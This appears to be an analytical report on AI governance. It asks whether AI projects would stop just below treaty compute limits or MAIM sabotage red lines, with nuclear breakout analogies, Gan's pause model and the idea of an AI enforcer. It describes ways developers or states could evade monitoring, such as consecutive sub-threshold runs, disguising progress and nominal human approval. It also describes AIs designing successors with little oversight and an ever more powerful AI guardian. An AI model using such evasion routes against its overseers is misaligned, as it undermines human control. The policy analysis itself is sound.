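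A project could go from the limit to far beyond it quickly. The draft agreement lets people go on using existing AI, so large data centres would keep running. An H100 can do 990 trillion operations a second. A data centre with 100,000 of them, running at full speed, could do 10^24 operations in less than three hours and 10^26, a hundred times the limit, in about 12 days. Real training runs use the chips less efficiently and might take twice as long. This is the AI equivalent of breakout time, and like breakout time it leaves out the design work. But a project that had stopped just under the cap would already have the staff, code and data for a large run. It could hedge as a threshold state does, obeying the limit while keeping the means to pass it quickly.

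More projects might stop just below the draft's lower limit than just below its ban. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a fuller text published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require a developer to report any run above 10^22 operations in advance, hand over all its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data and wait up to 30 days, or longer if the agency asked for more time. Below 10^22 a developer would have no obligations, so one that cared more about secrecy than size would stay under that limit.

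Under the same text, governments may not split up groups of chips to bring each one under the limit of 16, link small groups together, or rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring. The limits on chips and training support each other fairly well, because a secret run on one small group would be slow. Sixteen H100s running nonstop would need about a week to do 10^22 operations and two years to do 10^24. The limit on further training of a finished model, 10^23 operations per run, may be weaker. A developer could try several runs in a row, each just below 10^23, unless the agency treated them as one. The developer would still have to report each run above 10^22, so it could hardly do this unnoticed, but it could argue that it had broken no rule.

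### How a fixed limit drifts

A compute limit restricts the computation used to train a model, but the danger comes from what the model can do. If training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. After t years, a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one from a run 3^t times larger at the start. It would match an initial run ten times larger after log 10 / log 3 years, or about 2.1. If the compute needed fell to a sixth each year, this would take about 1.3 years.

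| Years under the limit | Equivalent of a 10^24 run, threefold improvement a year | Equivalent of a 10^24 run, sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

At the slower rate of threefold a year, even a run of 10^22 operations, which nobody would monitor, would match today's banned run after about 4.2 years. Small groups of chips would also become more dangerous. A group of 16 H100s now needs two years to do the equivalent of 10^24 operations, but after two years of improvement at that rate it would need only 81 days.

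The agency could lower the limit to keep up. With threefold improvement each year, it would have to cut the limit to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two, and 10^22 after a little over four. An unchanged limit would permit more capability every year.

Because of this problem, Scher and colleagues would restrict research on training methods as well as compute. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, so interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work could cover them. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized runs used only approved methods. Even a partly successful ban would help a great deal. If it held improvement in methods to 30 percent a year, a capped run would take almost nine years to match what one ten times larger can do today. But research on methods is much harder to see by satellite than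 a data centre is, and a cap on training does not limit the compute used to run a finished model.

The effect of the drift depends on what the enforcer cares about, although this is an inference and not part of the draft. If the enforcer acts only on the compute limit, developers can stay at it for years while their models become more capable. If it acts on capability and uses compute as a rough guide, a project that never exceeds the limit will eventually cross the trigger point without doing anything new. The project would be like a state whose uranium stock grows while its centrifuges run, except that it could not see how much capability it had built up.

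### What neither side can see

MAIM sets no numerical threshold for AI projects to stay just below. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did not define their red line precisely. Hendrycks later gave the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He said this would probably take months, and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford considers the imprecise red line a weakness, because nuclear deterrence depends partly on everyone knowing what counts as a nuclear attack.

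Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to such critics that if a state's AIs began designing their successors with little human oversight, even its allies would be alarmed, since they too could lose control of the result. That makes a strong reaction to such extensive automation more likely, but it doesn't show how close to the line a project could safely go. The word "fully" also leaves room for evasion. A project that kept a few people to approve the AIs' experiments could claim to be below the line while getting most of the benefit, much as Israel, by leaving its nuclear weapons untested, could say it had not "introduced" them.

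Other states would also find it hard to tell how far a project had come. AI Frontiers argues that chips, compute and data centres, which are the easiest things to watch, are poor guides to progress because better algorithms and data can matter as much. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less computing than its American rivals. The Modern War Institute compares this difficulty with the detection of the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, when aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive traces. No comparable test exists for superintelligence, and it may take time for anyone, even the developer, to agree that it has arrived.

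Companies might also reveal less of their capabilities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They report that 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. Their chart of the answers shows weaker support, with half of the 20 people who had a clear view expecting research-capable models to stay inside the companies. They had invited 182 people, so those who agreed to talk may not be typical. The interviewees disagreed over whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured more transparency. If the best models stay private, a project's public products will understate how advanced it is, and rivals will know this.

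A rival in that position can make two mistakes. AI Frontiers gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a dash towards superintelligence and sabotage it. They could also miss a new design and do nothing until it was too late. As with secret nuclear programmes, the less an enforcer stands to lose by attacking, the weaker the suspicion on which it will act, and the less safe it is to stay just below the line.

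AI Frontiers adds that each side would know this about the other. A government that expected an attack might attack first, and one that wanted to avoid attack might spread false information to make its project look less advanced. After 1981, Iraq similarly used its treaty membership as cover.

An AI project may know no more than the enforcer does about its own capabilities, as OpenAI's uncertainty over Astra showed. In the model of nuclear programmes, a state with this kind of doubt stayed well below the trigger even when it knew where the trigger was.

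Progress may also be too quick for anyone to stop at a chosen point. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the period from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Because better models speed up the research, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only about three. Gan's equations imply that the last fifth takes about three weeks. A project that meant to stop four-fifths of the way would have those three weeks to notice that it had gone too far, and its rivals would have no more time than that to react.

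This suggests that AI projects would spread over a wide range, depending on how much they fear attack, rather than cluster just below the line. It also suggests that some would cross the line, because they didn't know they had reached it or because their rivals might not know they had.

### When sabotage only delays

In the model of nuclear programmes, a strike destroys everything. Sabotage of an AI project might only corrupt one training run or shut a data centre for some weeks. Suppose the trigger is again equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 100, but sabotage destroys half of what the project has built and does no other harm. The project's best level then rises from 50 to 90, where the chance of an attack is seven in eight.

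A project would cross even a known trigger if sabotage were mild enough. If the trigger is at 60, a project that goes on to 100 and is certain to lose 30 percent ends with 70, which is better than stopping. Stopping is better only if the loss is more than 40 percent. So enforcers who rely on light sabotage should expect projects to cross their line and put up with the damage, as Iran did for years with faulty centrifuges and assassinated scientists.

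However, an enforcer could sabotage the same project repeatedly, and a delay might ruin a project's chances in a close race. Heavier attacks would restore the incentive to stop below the trigger, but they would also increase the enforcer's own losses, since the other side could hit back. A government that would lose little by using a computer virus but a great deal by bombing a rival's data centres has a low trigger for the virus and a much higher one for bombing. Projects may then stay below the trigger for bombing while ignoring the one for the virus.

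### How a pause shortens the last step

A treaty might solve the problem of visibility by letting each side inspect the other. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long such a treaty could last. In the main example, two countries, one six months behind the other, stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research. The follower normally advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and Gan calls this learning diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks and stops when the follower catches up.

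For this reason a follower needs longer than six months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan writes u for the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace, the time to catch up is the original lead multiplied by

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

A follower that did everything itself would have u near 0 and a multiplier near 1. If four-fifths of its progress came from the leader, u would be about 4 and the multiplier about 2, so a six-month lead would last a year. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain around six months, but this counts only the first kind of lead.

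Suppose both countries pause AI development as agreed but keep installing chips, so that their computing power doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same. However, a project started secretly in the second year would have much more computing power than one started immediately, so it would take less time to overtake the leader's paused project.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Monitoring needed to deter it (expected findings a month) | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
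|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The last two columns come from a game in which each country scores 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats scores 3.2 if undetected, but if the other side discovers the cheating in time, both race and the cheating country scores 1.0. Cheating therefore gives no advantage once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. That is a fairly modest requirement, but inspectors have to meet it before the cheating country catches up, and the time it needs to do so halves in two years. Inspectors must then be twice as likely to find something in any given month, and in Gan's example the cost of monitoring rises in proportion. After 18.9 months, each country's monitoring cost exceeds the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating,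 and both would rather race.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the date means little by itself. Halving the cost of monitoring changes it to 31.8 months, and if the cost doubles, the countries never agree. If both sides had to do the same safety research, which makes cooperation safer, it would be 25.5 months. The direction of the change depends much less on the chosen numbers. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start. If two countries had equal models, any secret advance would immediately put the one that cheated ahead. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the same example the leader resumes on schedule and still finishes first. So the time a follower needs to catch up matters most if even a temporary lead gives a country something it can use.

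The two projects in the example show pure clustering, since both stop exactly at a line and stay there. Their models' capability stays the same while the last step takes less and less time, as it did for Iran when it held down its stock of enriched uranium in 2013 but added centrifuges. An enforcer that looked only at capability would see full compliance, but one that looked at the time left to respond would grow steadily more nervous and might lower its trigger point or act while it still could. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise expect deterrence between AI powers to be temporary as technology advances.

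The remedy is to limit the chips as well as the models. In Gan's example, the agreement lasts 10.9 months if compute doubles every three months and 18.9 months if it doubles every six, so slower growth should extend it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests more broadly that countries could lengthen breakout times by cutting back capabilities and infrastructure. This would mean giving up data centres that also serve ordinary customers. To lengthen Iran's breakout time, the 2015 deal limited its centrifuges as well as its stock of enriched uranium.

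*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a different model of the race. Verification slows both sides during development but makes the final breakout stage less stable. Fear of disaster doesn't help much either, because a catastrophe that would strike both sides whoever caused it counts equally against waiting and moving, so it cancels out of the decision about when to move. If that is right, the shared danger alone will not lead projects to keep a safety margin, and an enforcer would have to give them another reason to do so.

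### Uranium, chips and AI compared

The five conditions for clustering hold to different degrees for uranium, chips and AI. AI has two columns because a limit on training compute is very different from a threat of sabotage based on capability. The entries for AI are judgements about arrangements that nobody has tried.

| Condition | Uranium enrichment | Chips for China | Training compute under a treaty | AI capability under threat of sabotage |
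|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger is known | Seldom; Israel came close in 2012 | Yes, as a published number | Yes, though the agency could change it | No |
| An actor can measure its own position | Well for the fuel, less well for the weapon | Almost exactly | Almost exactly | Roughly, and only after training |
| It can hold that position | Yes for the stock, but centrifuges and skills accumulate | Yes | Yes for compute, but capability drifts upwards | With difficulty, if progress speeds up near the line |
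| It is safe below the line | Not in Iran's case by 2025 | For about a year, until the rule changed | Only while rivals have time to respond to cheating | Doubtful, because of false alarms |
| Crossing brings punishment | Sometimes; North Korea escaped | Usually | Unknown | Unknown, and sabotage may only delay |

On these judgements, projects are most likely to cluster just below a treaty limit on training compute, and least likely to cluster just below a capability threshold under MAIM. A researcher who found dozens of runs just under 10^24 operations would learn how developers respond to the limit. The models from those runs could still differ greatly in ability, because one developer's methods might be two years ahead of another's, so the treaty could produce a cluster without providing the safety it was meant to.

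### What an AI enforcer would change

An AI enforcer with the powers Bostrom and Goertzel describe could in principle watch many projects continuously. How far projects would then go has to be inferred from the models of nuclear programmes and from Gan's.

If an AI enforcer measured capability better than people can, and told projects what it had measured, its trigger point would be easier to predict. In the model, narrowing the range of possible triggers from 20–100 to 58–62 would move a project up from 50 to 58. Good measurement therefore moves projects closer together and closer to the line. It could also end the drift, because the enforcer would no longer need compute as a substitute for capability. None of this would happen if the AI kept its measurements secret. Projects would still have to guess where the better-informed enforcer's line was, and the uncertain ones would stay well below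 it or hide.

AI Frontiers cautions against relying on AI verification tools before they exist. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect AI to help with verification eventually, but AI systems might reach dangerous capability levels first.

A faster response would bring the trigger point down close to the stated red line. In the earlier example, an enforcer with a line at 60 held back until 80 because a war would leave it 20 points worse off. If stopping a training run left it only 2 points worse off, it would act at 62. A project could then no longer advance in small steps and see after each one that the enforcer had not acted. A faster response would also help an agreement last. In Gan's example, a two-month delay in responding makes the agreement end at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

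However, a fast enforcer with little to lose might act on very thin evidence. If it lost 2 points by halting a project and 100 by missing a dangerous one, it might be wrong 49 times in 50. The harm from these mistakes depends on how the enforcer acts. A mistaken air strike kills people and can start a war. Under the annotated draft treaty, the agency can instead order a developer to pause a run until the agency thinks it safe to continue, so a mistake wastes weeks.

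If an enforcer simply halted every run that reached the line and punished nobody, projects would press right up against it, because they would need no safety margin. A lorry driver with a speed limiter likewise has no reason to stay below the maximum, because the only consequence of reaching it is that the lorry stops accelerating. As long as the enforcer never failed to halt a run, it would get the densest cluster and the fewest attempts to hide of any case in this report. If it failed, even briefly, many projects would be in a position to cross at the same time.

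An enforcer might also lower its line as projects came near. If projects knew the rule, this would amount to having a lower fixed line. For example, if the line started at 60 and fell by half a point for every point by which a project exceeded 40, the project and the line would meet at about 53, and everyone would stop there. If the line moved without a known rule, projects that expected it to fall as they approached would hold back or conceal their progress. Soviet factory managers held back production for a similar reason, because planners raised the next year's target to match whatever they had achieved.

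Whether AI projects would still stop just below the threshold depends on what they could keep after it was lowered. Nvidia kept its earnings from chips it had already sold, whereas Iran lost its enrichment plants. The annotated draft treaty allows the agency's director-general to change a threshold at once when waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Developers who expected a lower threshold would hurry to finish the largest permitted training runs first if they could keep the resulting models. They would have much less reason to train those models if a lower threshold meant deleting them.

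A guardian also has to stay ahead of the projects it polices. Goertzel wanted the AI nanny to have a strong inhibition against rapidly increasing its own intelligence. This would make it safer for people but turn it into something like Gan's halted leader. Other projects would learn less from it as they got closer, but growing compute would still shorten the time they needed to overtake it. The guardian would have to keep lowering its line or limit everyone's chips. If it were allowed to improve along with the technology, it could let the line rise too, and projects could follow at a fixed distance. People would then depend on an increasingly powerful guardian, with every other project kept too weak to check it.
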